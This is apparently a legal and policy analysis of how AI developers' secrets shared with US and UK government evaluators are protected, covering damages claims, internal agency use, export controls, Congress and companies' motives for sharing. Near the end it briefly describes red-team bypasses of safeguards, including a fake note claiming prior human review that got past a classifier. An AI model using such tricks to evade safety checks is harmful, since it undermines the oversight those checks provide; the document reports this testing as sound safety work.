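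The other exception bars suits over a list of intentional wrongs, such as deceit and interference with contract rights. Misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of confidence aren't on the list, so the court allowed those claims even if someone at the FDA had posted the information deliberately.

The court decided only that the case could go forward. The lawyer Petrillo (2005) pointed out in *Another View* that Jerome Stevens would still have to prove its damages at trial. The FDA had already said that it had checked competitors' applications and found that none used the secrets.

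The Tort Claims Act has other limits that matter for AI testing. It doesn't cover wrongs by independent contractors or claims that arise in a foreign country, which could exclude a leak by the British institute. It covers federal employees only when they act within the scope of their jobs, so it probably doesn't cover an evaluator who emails a secret to a friend for private reasons. The company must state an exact sum in its claim to the agency, even though it may not yet know how far the secret has spread, and it normally can't ask the court for more later.

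A company also can't avoid the rules on contract claims by suing in tort. U.S. Marine, a boatbuilder, had won damages in a district court because the Navy misused its technical drawings, which the Navy had obtained under a contract with a different company. In 2013, the Federal Circuit held that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims because the Navy's duty of secrecy came from that contract.

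### Trade secret statutes

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue someone who misappropriates it. The Act covers "all forms and types" of technical and business information (Nemec, Casey and Melillo, 2018, *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA*), so a description of a classifier can easily qualify.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1833, nobody can use the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 to sue over "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body. A company could argue that a disclosure that violates the Trade Secrets Act isn't lawful. But the company still couldn't win money from the federal government under the 2016 law, because Congress didn't clearly consent to suits against the United States when it passed that law. State trade secret statutes don't overcome federal immunity either, though they can define the wrong in a tort claim.

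The 2016 law is more useful against a rival that finds the secret. If the rival learns that it received someone else's trade secret by accident before it has materially changed its position, the company may be able to stop it from using the information. The company should therefore write to likely readers on the day it discovers the mistake, though this won't help once the whole industry knows the secret.

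### The classifier description published by mistake

Suppose a NIST employee accidentally attaches the ten-page classifier description to a public web page. The company notices five days later, after several rivals have downloaded the file.

If the company signed NIST's template cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), it should sue for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims. The company marked every page, and NIST promised not to give the information to others without written consent. The agreement protects NIST when it concludes that the law requires disclosure, but NIST can't use that clause here because it never consulted the company.

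NIST's best defence is that it promised only its "best efforts" to keep the information confidential. The company would have to show that carelessness led to the publication, for example that nobody checked the attachment before it went online. In *Spectrum Sciences* the Air Force had made a stricter promise, so a company with enough bargaining power should ask NIST to replace "best efforts" with a plain duty not to disclose.

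A tort suit would probably be a mistake here. An earlier ruling in the nutritional-bar case, summarised in Midpage's *D'Andrea Bros. v. United States*, held that a tort claim arising from the CRADA belonged in the Court of Federal Claims too. If the company started in a district court, it could spend a year or more arguing over which court should hear the case.

A company that shares a model under a non-binding MOU can't sue the government for breaching it. The company might argue that the two sides' conduct created an unwritten contract, but both agreed that the MOU created no legal obligations, which is strong evidence that neither intended a contract. Vanda Pharmaceuticals' claim against the government for breach of an unwritten contract failed, according to Crowell's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals States a Fifth Amendment Claim Against the Government for Taking* (2024).

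A takings claim has a little more support. The MOU contains an express promise of confidentiality, which Monsanto lacked before 1972. But Monsanto's successful argument for the next period was based on a statute. A judge may also doubt that a company can reasonably rely on a promise that it agreed was unenforceable. The company would also have to persuade the judge that an accidental disclosure can be a taking.

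That leaves tort as the best option. The facts resemble those in *Jerome Stevens*, and since there is no contract, the government can't easily argue that the claim is really a contract claim. The company must file its claim with NIST within two years. It must also show that the publication was misappropriation or breach of confidence under state law. The marked pages and the MOU's promise are good evidence that NIST's staff knew they had to keep the description secret.

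### Putting a price on a short-lived secret

Under either agreement, the company has to prove what the classifier description was worth on the day NIST published it. Spectrum could point to one buyer, a published quantity and a price per machine. An AI company usually sells access to a model, not to its classifier, so it would first have to work out how much of its revenue depends on the classifier.

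The secret's short life makes the amount even harder to prove. Suppose the classifier gives the company an advantage worth $2 million a month, and rivals would need ten months from the launch to develop something as good. Ignoring risk and interest, the secret is worth $20 million on launch day. If NIST publishes it eight months later, only two months of the advantage remain, worth $4 million.

If the government's expert persuades the judge that rivals would have needed nine months instead of ten, the launch-day figure falls by a tenth, to $18 million, and the figure for the later publication falls by half, to $2 million. Nobody can reliably predict to the month when a rival will invent something, especially when rivals keep their research secret.

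Judges accept a "fair and reasonable approximation" of the company's loss, and they generally ignore later events that a buyer couldn't have anticipated at the time of the breach. If a university unexpectedly published the same method a month after NIST's mistake, the government shouldn't be able to use the publication to reduce the award. But a buyer of AI secrets would know that such publications are common and would offer less for that reason.

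The company may not have to prove that a particular rival used the description. That could be hard to prove, because a rival can build the method into a closed model where outsiders can't see it. Judge Allegra cited a leading summary of trade secret law under which, when public disclosure destroys a secret, the owner can claim the secret's value. If NIST had sent the description to only one rival, the secret might keep some of its value, and the company would need evidence of what that rival did with the description.

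Any of these claims would be easier to prove if the company kept dated records of what it spent on the classifier, any offers to license it, and its own estimates of how far behind its rivals are. Spectrum lost the argument over its profit margin because it couldn't produce such records.

### What money can't repair

Damages work best when a secret is mainly a source of income. A frontier model's design is also a source of income, but disclosing it could cause far larger losses than any in these cases. If a complete technical description let a rival skip a year of research, the company might lose customers, see its share price fall and be in a weaker position in the next round of development. A court may well reject the last of these harms as speculative, even if the company cares about it most.

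Litigation is also much slower than AI development. Nearly eight years passed between the Air Force's draft specifications and Spectrum's award. A company that lost its lead in 2027 and received compensation in 2035 would have to finance several generations of models in the meantime.

The government pays most judgments of this kind from a permanent Treasury fund, so the centre's small budget doesn't limit what a company can recover. But for the same reason, the centre itself may lose little if it mishandles a secret, so the threat of a lawsuit gives its managers only a weak reason to be careful.

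The company can seek a court order against an American rival that downloaded the classifier description, but it has little hope of enforcing one against a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous criminal. The company might recover the cost of building a replacement classifier. But attackers could use the description to get dangerous help from the model in the weeks before the replacement is ready, and the company's award wouldn't compensate the people they harmed.

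## Use of shared information inside government

Sharing a secret with the government can harm a company even if the secret never leaves the government. A regulator could open an investigation based on the test report, or a purchasing official could drop the company as a supplier because of it. Most of the legal instruments restrict disclosure to outsiders and do little to limit use inside the government. FOIA governs requests from the public, and the Trade Secrets Act punishes employees who reveal secrets but does not punish officials for acting on what they have properly learned.

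The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems, according to Tom's Hardware. The revised MOUs with Anthropic and OpenAI reflect that plan, but outsiders can't tell whether the MOUs let regulators see test results. The 2015 cybersecurity-sharing law limits what regulators can do with reports of cyber threats and defences, but no comparable statute covers the rest of an AI evaluation.

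### Other agencies that join the tests

Federal agencies can generally exchange information for official purposes unless a statute or an agreement forbids it. NIST's governing statute, 15 U.S.C. 272, directs the agency to cooperate with other agencies on standards but doesn't mention business secrets. The Trade Secrets Act contains no exception for federal colleagues, so on a literal reading a NIST evaluator needs legal authority even to describe a classifier to someone at the NSA. But prosecution seems very unlikely if both employees were doing their jobs, so the Act is not a reliable way for a company to keep its material inside NIST.

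A document keeps some legal protection when one agency shares it with another. The Trade Secrets Act also forbids the receiving agency's employees to disclose it to outsiders. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act (44 U.S.C. 3510), the secrecy rules and penalties that applied to the first agency also apply to the second. However, that provision covers only a "collection of information", which usually means asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The centre has announced testing agreements with only five developers, so the provision probably doesn't apply.

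No general statute requires the centre to tell a company that it has passed material to another agency. The Commerce Department's notice rule applies to FOIA requests, not to material that NIST sends to another agency such as the NSA. A company with a CRADA on NIST's template has more protection, because NIST normally needs the company's written consent before passing material on.

Suppose NSA staff help with the cyber tests in the running example and keep a copy of the test report. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which buys AI models. Unless the company negotiated a limit, NSA staff could probably show the report to the department's purchasing officials, and the company might never find out.

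### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives companies a reason to worry about that route. Anthropic had a $200 million contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that the company posed a significant supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

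Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, because that law concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product, in the statute's sense, by training restrictions into it, even with good motives. The Pentagon's ban therefore stands, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

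None of these accounts reports that the Pentagon used evaluation data. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, which the company had openly defended. The closest reported link to the Commerce Department centre is that some officials thought the White House forced out its director in April because of the feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times.

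The ruling still matters to any company that describes its safeguards to evaluators. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. In the running example, the ten-page classifier description explains what the company has chosen to block, so a purchasing official who received it from the evaluators would have a list of those restrictions. The company can't hide restrictions that a customer will run into anyway, but it would probably rather explain them itself.

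### Regulators and prosecutors

Regulators can normally ask other agencies for information, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has especially broad power to do so. Under 15 U.S.C. 48, other departments must give the FTC all the records they hold on a company within its jurisdiction if the President directs them to. The statute doesn't require anyone to tell the company.

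Prosecutors can also receive material from civil agencies if officials don't trick the company into supplying it. In *United States v. Stringer* (2008), the Ninth Circuit let prosecutors pursue a fraud case with evidence the Securities and Exchange Commission had gathered in a civil investigation. The commission had warned the defendants in a standard form that it might share the evidence, and it hadn't lied to them about the prosecutors' involvement. If evaluators promised to use a document only for safety tests while secretly collecting it for prosecutors, the company could argue deception, but it would need the promise in writing.

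A regulator with subpoena power can also demand the company's own copy of the classifier description, and no agreement with NIST prevents that. Limits on what NIST can pass on therefore matter most when the regulator wouldn't otherwise know what to ask for.

State regulators are in a weaker position than federal agencies to obtain shared information. A federal evaluator who sent a company's secret to a state attorney general would be disclosing it outside the federal government, and the Trade Secrets Act would require legal authority for that disclosure.

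### The export-control directive of June 12

The Commerce Department houses both the evaluation centre and the export-control office, so test results could pass between them without leaving the department. On June 12, 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

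*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thought the department had most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without a published proposal or public comments. Such a letter leaves a company almost no time to dispute the evidence.

Anthropic worked with government evaluators to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had also told the government several times that it planned to release the model on June 9, and officials hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

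Published accounts trace the directive to Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and don't show that results from these voluntary tests led to it. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. At least five other companies also called senior officials. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention, but didn't say whether this was before or after the directive.

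Anthropic could not easily find out what evidence officials had relied on, because the letter gave no details of the security concern and the company had received only verbal evidence by that evening. A developer in that position can't rule out that officials are using something it shared voluntarily.

Evaluators' findings affected how long the controls lasted. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and Anthropic made more, according to the official who spoke to Axios. The department withdrew the controls on June 30. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave a friendlier account, writing that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, government evaluators tested a company's safeguards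 while regulators were deciding whether it could sell its product. These tests were separate from the voluntary ones before launch, and Anthropic had reason to cooperate with them because it wanted the controls lifted.

In his letter withdrawing the controls, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to inform the government of "any malicious activity", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In the passage the newspaper quoted, he didn't mention any limit on how officials could use such reports.

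### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to question the companies' top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

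The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI directly and will send demands to third parties later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Neither outlet reports that the FTC has requested or received test results from the Commerce Department centre.

The FTC may still get some of the same documents from the company. In the running example, a demand for records on safeguards would probably cover the classifier description and any copy of the test report that the evaluators had given the company.

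The company would get more protection by answering the FTC's demand than by volunteering the same description to the centre. 15 U.S.C. 57b-2 exempts material that the FTC obtains by compulsory process in an investigation from FOIA. If Congress asks for anything the company designated as confidential, the FTC must immediately notify the company, but a company that volunteers information to the centre has no equivalent right to notice.

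### The White House

The President supervises the executive agencies, so White House officials can normally ask the centre for test results. No statute requires the centre to tell the company that it has shared them. White House staff are federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act still forbids them to leak what they receive.

By the autumn, the centre's staff were working more closely with the White House. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that they had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross, the White House's cyber director, and Kratsios, its science adviser, to share in running the centre, according to CNA, citing The Information. A White House official said the plan to move three of the centre's senior staff was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

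The Associated Press doesn't report that the White House received or used any company's evaluation data. Critics in its story worried that decisions might be politicised and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Supporters of the arrangement thought working closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money.

An evaluator's findings could also reach other officials who advise the President on AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, serves on the President's Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press. Engadget reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the White House's AI task force, which appears to be the same body. If an evaluator briefed that group on a model's weaknesses, the Pentagon, a major customer, and the FTC, a regulator, could learn of them in the same meeting.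 There is no report of such a briefing, but a confidentiality clause that covers only documents wouldn't prevent a spoken one.

### Congress

NIST can't cite FOIA's Exemption 4 to refuse a congressional committee's request, because FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress" (5 U.S.C. 552(d)). The executive branch applies this rule to committees and their chairs, and generally treats other members who ask on their own like ordinary requesters. The executive branch can resist a committee on other grounds, such as executive privilege, and the committee can respond with a subpoena.

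Companies have little chance of stopping an agency from giving their information to Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), an oil company sued to keep its estimates of natural gas reserves from a House subcommittee. The D.C. Circuit let the FTC hand them over, because giving information to Congress isn't the same as making it public. An AI company could argue that its case is different because the CRADA statute flatly bans disclosure, but courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to keep information from itself.

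No general statute requires NIST to warn a company before giving its documents to a congressional committee. Once the committee has a document, it decides who sees it. Members can't be prosecuted for what they reveal in their legislative work. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court accepted that this immunity covered a senator who had read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. A rival can't use FOIA to get the committee's copy, because FOIA doesn't apply to Congress.

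The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has stricter rules. Under 31 U.S.C. 716, it must keep a record as confidential as the agency that supplied it had to, and GAO staff face the same penalties for leaks as that agency's staff. If a committee wants to check how well the centre tests models, the company could suggest that the committee ask GAO to do it.

In August, lawmakers began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments, according to the Associated Press. There are no reports of a committee obtaining a company's evaluation material.

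### Foreign evaluators

American and British evaluators often test the same models. CAISI completed its 2025 evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). NIST didn't say in the announcement what company material the two organisations could exchange.

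US law gives NIST only general permission to work with foreign governments on standards. Under *Chrysler*, that permission is weak authority for sending them a company's trade secrets, so NIST would be wise to get the company's written consent first. No statute separately requires NIST to notify the company.

Export controls can also block the exchange. As written, the June 12 directive covered British evaluators because it applied to every foreign national in any country. A company that relies on British tests should plan for the possibility that the US government will stop them without warning.

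British law governs a document once it reaches London. The institute is part of a government department, so people can request its records under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, which has exemptions for information received in confidence and for commercial interests. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current or former officials to make a damaging disclosure of confidential information obtained from another state. That could cover a classifier description that NIST sent to London, but not one that the company sent itself. However, the company can negotiate its own terms when it deals directly with the British institute. None of the published accounts shows that a British regulator has used evaluation data.

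### The case for letting regulators act

Suppose the evaluators in the running example find that the model gives reliable instructions for making a nerve agent even with its safeguards on, and the company plans to launch it anyway. If the agreement let them use their findings only for research, they couldn't warn anyone with the power to stop the launch. Spending public money on tests under those terms would be hard to justify. By contrast, the federal highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, according to the Associated Press.

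AI developers accept part of this argument. In its June 12 statement protesting the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory third-party testing for cyber risks, biological weapons and two other dangers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A company that wants such a law can hardly object in principle to regulators seeing test results, though it can still object to how they obtain and use them.

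The June dispute also shows that a total ban on regulatory use could hurt the company it was meant to protect. Anthropic found that less capable models, including some from other developers, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. Regulators who can't consult evaluators may act on a worse source, such as an alarmed business partner. If the centre had been forbidden to advise other officials, Anthropic might have waited longer to get its models back.

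But companies have good reason to fear unlimited government use of the information they share. One person familiar with the June directive told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". A developer that expects an honest report of a flaw to take its product off the market within hours has a reason to tell evaluators less.

A reasonable compromise would let evaluators warn regulators about a serious and urgent danger, but require them to tell the company at the same time. Regulators couldn't use the company's documents to punish it for past conduct or to win an unrelated dispute. The parties would have to agree on what counts as serious. Anthropic has proposed giving each method of bypassing safeguards a score based on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. An agreement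 could allow a warning above a certain score, although the evaluators and the company might still disagree about the score.

### Contract terms that would limit use

Because the statutes leave so much room, a company has to negotiate most limits on internal use. These terms would help the company in the running example:

| Term | What the company would ask for | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
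| Purpose limit | Officials use the classifier description and test report only to test and improve safeguards | NIST's 2018 CRADA template limits use of proprietary information to the research plan |
| Named personnel | Only listed people get a login or read the documents | The template limits NIST's team to NIST employees, and the voluntary framework reportedly restricts who can use a model |
| Limits on transfer | Another agency signs the same terms before it receives anything, and the company gets notice | The template requires written consent for transfers, unless a law requires disclosure |
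| Return or deletion | The centre returns or destroys the company's documents after the tests | The template includes this for material the company supplied |
| Exception for danger | Evaluators can warn a regulator about a serious and urgent risk, and tell the company at the same time | No public example in an AI testing agreement |

Nobody outside the five developers' agreements with the government knows whether they contain any of these terms. When its models returned to the market, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" wider early access to models and safeguards, and said it would notify officials of significant attacks on those systems. It announced no limits on how the government could use what it shared, though a company trying to repair its relationship with the government would be unlikely to publicize such limits.

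The purpose limit should cover what evaluators learn as well as the documents they receive. Otherwise an official could tell a regulator what the classifier description contains without sharing the document itself. The limit should also cover the release date, which a regulator could use to time an order for the week of the launch.

Even a binding clause can't override a statute. NIST couldn't use its agreement with the company to refuse a valid demand under 15 U.S.C. 48 or to keep a secret from a congressional committee. The company should therefore ask NIST to promise notice of any such demand where the law allows, so that the company can at least explain the document to the recipient.

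Federal records law also limits deletion. Agencies can generally destroy their records only on schedules approved by the National Archives, so NIST may have to keep the test report for years even if it promised to delete it. The company can avoid part of this problem by letting evaluators read the classifier description only on the company's servers.

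## How much companies have shared, and why

Five companies share models with the Commerce Department centre even though the law leaves large gaps in the protection of what they share. Their behaviour is the best evidence of how much those gaps matter to them, but nearly all of that evidence comes from the companies and the government, which both want the arrangement to look successful.

### Who takes part

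The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with CAISI since 2024, and that agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of companies working with it to five. NIST announced at the same time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but gave no breakdown. The figure doesn't mean that companies handed over 40 unreleased systems, because some evaluations may have tested products already on sale and several may have covered the same model.

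Meta is the most obvious company missing from the five, which also didn't include Amazon or Nvidia, though both build AI models. This doesn't show that any of them refused to cooperate. Meta and Nvidia reportedly agreed to the voluntary framework in August. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, so the centre can test those without an agreement, as it did with DeepSeek's.

### What evaluators received

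The most detailed accounts of access date from September 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with American and British government testers. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them, so testers could build an attack on a weakly protected version and then adapt it to better protected ones. Testers also received early prototypes of the company's classifiers and, at critical moments, talked to its staff every day.

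The deepest access described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) went to the British institute. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testers could keep attacking without being locked out. It also let them read the reasoning that its safety-monitoring models write out as they work. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

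| Type of access | Anthropic, to both governments | OpenAI, to CAISI | OpenAI, to the British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes, at several stages | Yes, for ChatGPT Agent | Yes, to prototypes |
| Models without some or all safeguards | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Prototype safeguards | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Internal policies on misuse | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
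| Live output from safety monitors | Classifier scores | Not mentioned | Monitors' written reasoning |
| Model weights or training methods | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the depth of the institute's access, mentioning non-public tools and details of safeguards from both companies. It is less certain that the gaps in the CAISI column reflect missing access, because OpenAI had worked with CAISI for more than a year on cyber, chemical and biological tests and may not have listed everything it supplied.

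Neither company specified how many days before release American testers got access. The best indication of timing is OpenAI's work with the British institute, which began in May 2025, about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out and three months before GPT-5. But OpenAI didn't tie that work to a particular launch, so the timing may not be typical.

The system cards, safety documents that the companies publish with new models, give a few later examples. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on CAISI's red-teaming for "ASL-4", a level on the company's scale of required protections. The section is among the biological tests, which suggests that the cooperation on dangerous capabilities continued after 2025.

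Private testers get similar access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-6 Astra that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Irregular, a security company, tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The US government also had access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, but perhaps not as an evaluator. OpenAI planned in *Path to Astra* (2026) to offer those capabilities first to a small group of "alpha testers". An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Officials may be using the model to defend their own networks rather than to check its safety.

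### What companies have kept back

No company has publicly reported giving federal evaluators its model weights, training data or training methods. NIST's statement that developers "provide CAISI with models" could mean that they give it login access or that they hand over copies. Companies may have supplied weights for a classified test without announcing it, but there's no evidence that they did.

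Companies have, however, given the government customer lists, which became known when the government defended its secrecy about trusted partners. A company may tell the government who its best customers are even if it won't share its model weights.

Companies also withhold written material about safeguards from the public. OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report for Astra because the full version contains details that attackers could use. It gave some of its biological threat scenarios to "select trusted third parties" but didn't name those parties, so outsiders can't tell whether they included federal evaluators.

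### Whether secrecy law explains the pattern

Anthropic's cooperation with the two governments began with "initial consultations", and within about a year the company was sharing unprotected models and its safeguard designs. Congress passed no new protection for AI test material in that time, which is some evidence that legal protection is not the main reason companies share. Anthropic may have negotiated better confidentiality terms in private, but growing trust between the two technical teams is at least as good an explanation for the increase.

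The comparison with Britain also suggests that law alone doesn't explain how much companies share. OpenAI described deeper access for British testers, to whom the US Trade Secrets Act doesn't apply, than for American ones. A year later, Anthropic left the British institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 while selected American organisations could use the model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. American secrecy law was the same both times. The export-control directive of June 2026 could have made Anthropic cautious, though eWeek doesn't establish that it did.

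Private testers provide a third comparison, because they can offer stronger legal protection than the government. A company can sign an enforceable nondisclosure agreement with SecureBio, for example, and nobody can use FOIA to request SecureBio's files. Yet public accounts don't show companies giving private testers much more than they give the government, which suggests that legal protection isn't their main concern. Both have received models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists CAISI, the British institute and the private evaluator METR together as outside testers of its models.

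Companies may withhold model weights because legal protection is too weak, because they fear theft, or because evaluators can do most of their work without them. OpenAI's practice suggests that it fears theft. It encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the model's weights, and has tightened access to them inside the company. Its employees are already bound by contracts and trade secret law, but OpenAI evidently doesn't consider that enough to deter theft.

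### Other reasons to share

The companies emphasise government expertise. Anthropic wrote that governments bring deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and its examples support the claim. Government testers got past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request. Another of their attacks disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw.

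Companies' need for government expertise is clearest in nuclear testing. Much of the information needed to judge a model's answers about weapon design is classified, so a company can't judge them alone or hire a private firm without clearances to do it. Anthropic reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration produced a classifier that it already uses on conversations with Claude. Anthropic planned to share the approach with competitors through an industry body, which suggests that it didn't regard this safeguard as a commercial secret. In biology and cybersecurity, private testers can supply much of the expertise that the government has, so expertise is a weaker reason to involve the government.

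Sharing models can also improve a company's reputation. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems" and listed greater adoption of AI among the results of its work with the two governments. When OpenAI first agreed to government testing, Schwartz argued in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that official approval would help the company win trust and that it wouldn't want a competitor to get that approval first. But the centre has stopped publishing its assessments, so companies now get less publicity from a good result. Their continued participation suggests they have other reasons too.

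Winning government sales is a plausible motive for sharing, though the companies don't mention it in these accounts. The centre advises on federal purchasing, and officials who have tested a model may be more willing to buy it. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reported that the administration wanted more agencies to use Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in their networks, and that the NSA kept working with the company during its dispute with the Pentagon. Testing and sales can therefore involve the same agencies, but this doesn't show that Anthropic shared its models to win contracts.

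Fear of mandatory rules probably matters more, because a company that stays out of the voluntary scheme strengthens the case for a compulsory one. Before President Trump signed the voluntary order in June 2026, officials had considered requiring government approval for new models, according to Business Standard. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, concluded that the order "appears intended to promote a similar result through voluntary participation".

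OpenAI, however, isn't trying to avoid all federal rules. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposed that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national safety regime. By cooperating with CAISI, OpenAI helps build the body it wants to be in charge.

Direct pressure from officials can explain some of the sharing in 2026 but not how it began. The September 2025 accounts describe extensive access well before the export-control directive. After the directive, Anthropic promised the government wider early access, and other developers could see how a dispute with officials might harm a company.

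### Doubts after the June order

Lawyers and policy analysts questioned what companies would gain by joining the voluntary framework. Grande (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* that unanswered questions about the trade-offs raised doubts about whether the arrangement would work. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that "many questions remain" about early access and sharing with trusted partners, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

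Some doubts concern how much control a company gives up. The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq pointed out, so a developer can't predict which customers officials will accept. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. She proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, do the assessments.

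The objection that most visibly accompanied a change in the order was about delay. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access, and the final version cut this to 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser who had lobbied against the draft, called the change "a game changer" because companies could run the government's tests alongside their other preparations. He had checked that the 30 days were calendar days because "every day counts" in the AI race, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order already promised confidentiality, but secrecy laws don't protect companies from delay.

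Private testing also makes the government's offer less attractive. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms, and a company can limit such a firm's access or end its services, as the Associated Press noted. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest developers are hiring their own evaluators. A developer might still need the government for classified knowledge and political goodwill.

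### A rule for deciding what to share

A company that weighs these considerations should share an item when

B > p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

B is the company's benefit from sharing, minus staff time and any delay, compared with its next best option, such as using a private tester. Each p is how much sharing raises the probability of a particular kind of loss, such as a leak. Each c is what that loss would cost the company after any compensation. The rule assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes. A company that a single loss could ruin would be more cautious.

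The rule also leaves out benefits to the public. If testers discover that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, most of the benefit of that discovery goes to people who will never buy the product. Withholding something from evaluators can therefore be in a company's interest even when sharing it would be better for the country.

Suppose the company in the running example is deciding whether to give evaluators interface access to its model without safeguards, or a copy of the weights for use on a classified network. Interface access is worth $10 million to it, mainly because testers may find flaws before launch. The weights would allow more thorough tests, worth $20 million. All the numbers here are invented, and the table gives amounts in millions of dollars:

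| Kind of loss | Interface, no legal protection | Interface, with legal protection | Weights, no legal protection | Weights, with legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records request | 30% × 20 = 6.0 | 2% × 20 = 0.4 | 30% × 5,000 = 1,500 | 0.02% × 5,000 = 1 |
| Leak | 5% × 30 = 1.5 | 3% × 30 = 0.9 | 0.5% × 5,000 = 25 | 0.3% × 5,000 = 15 |
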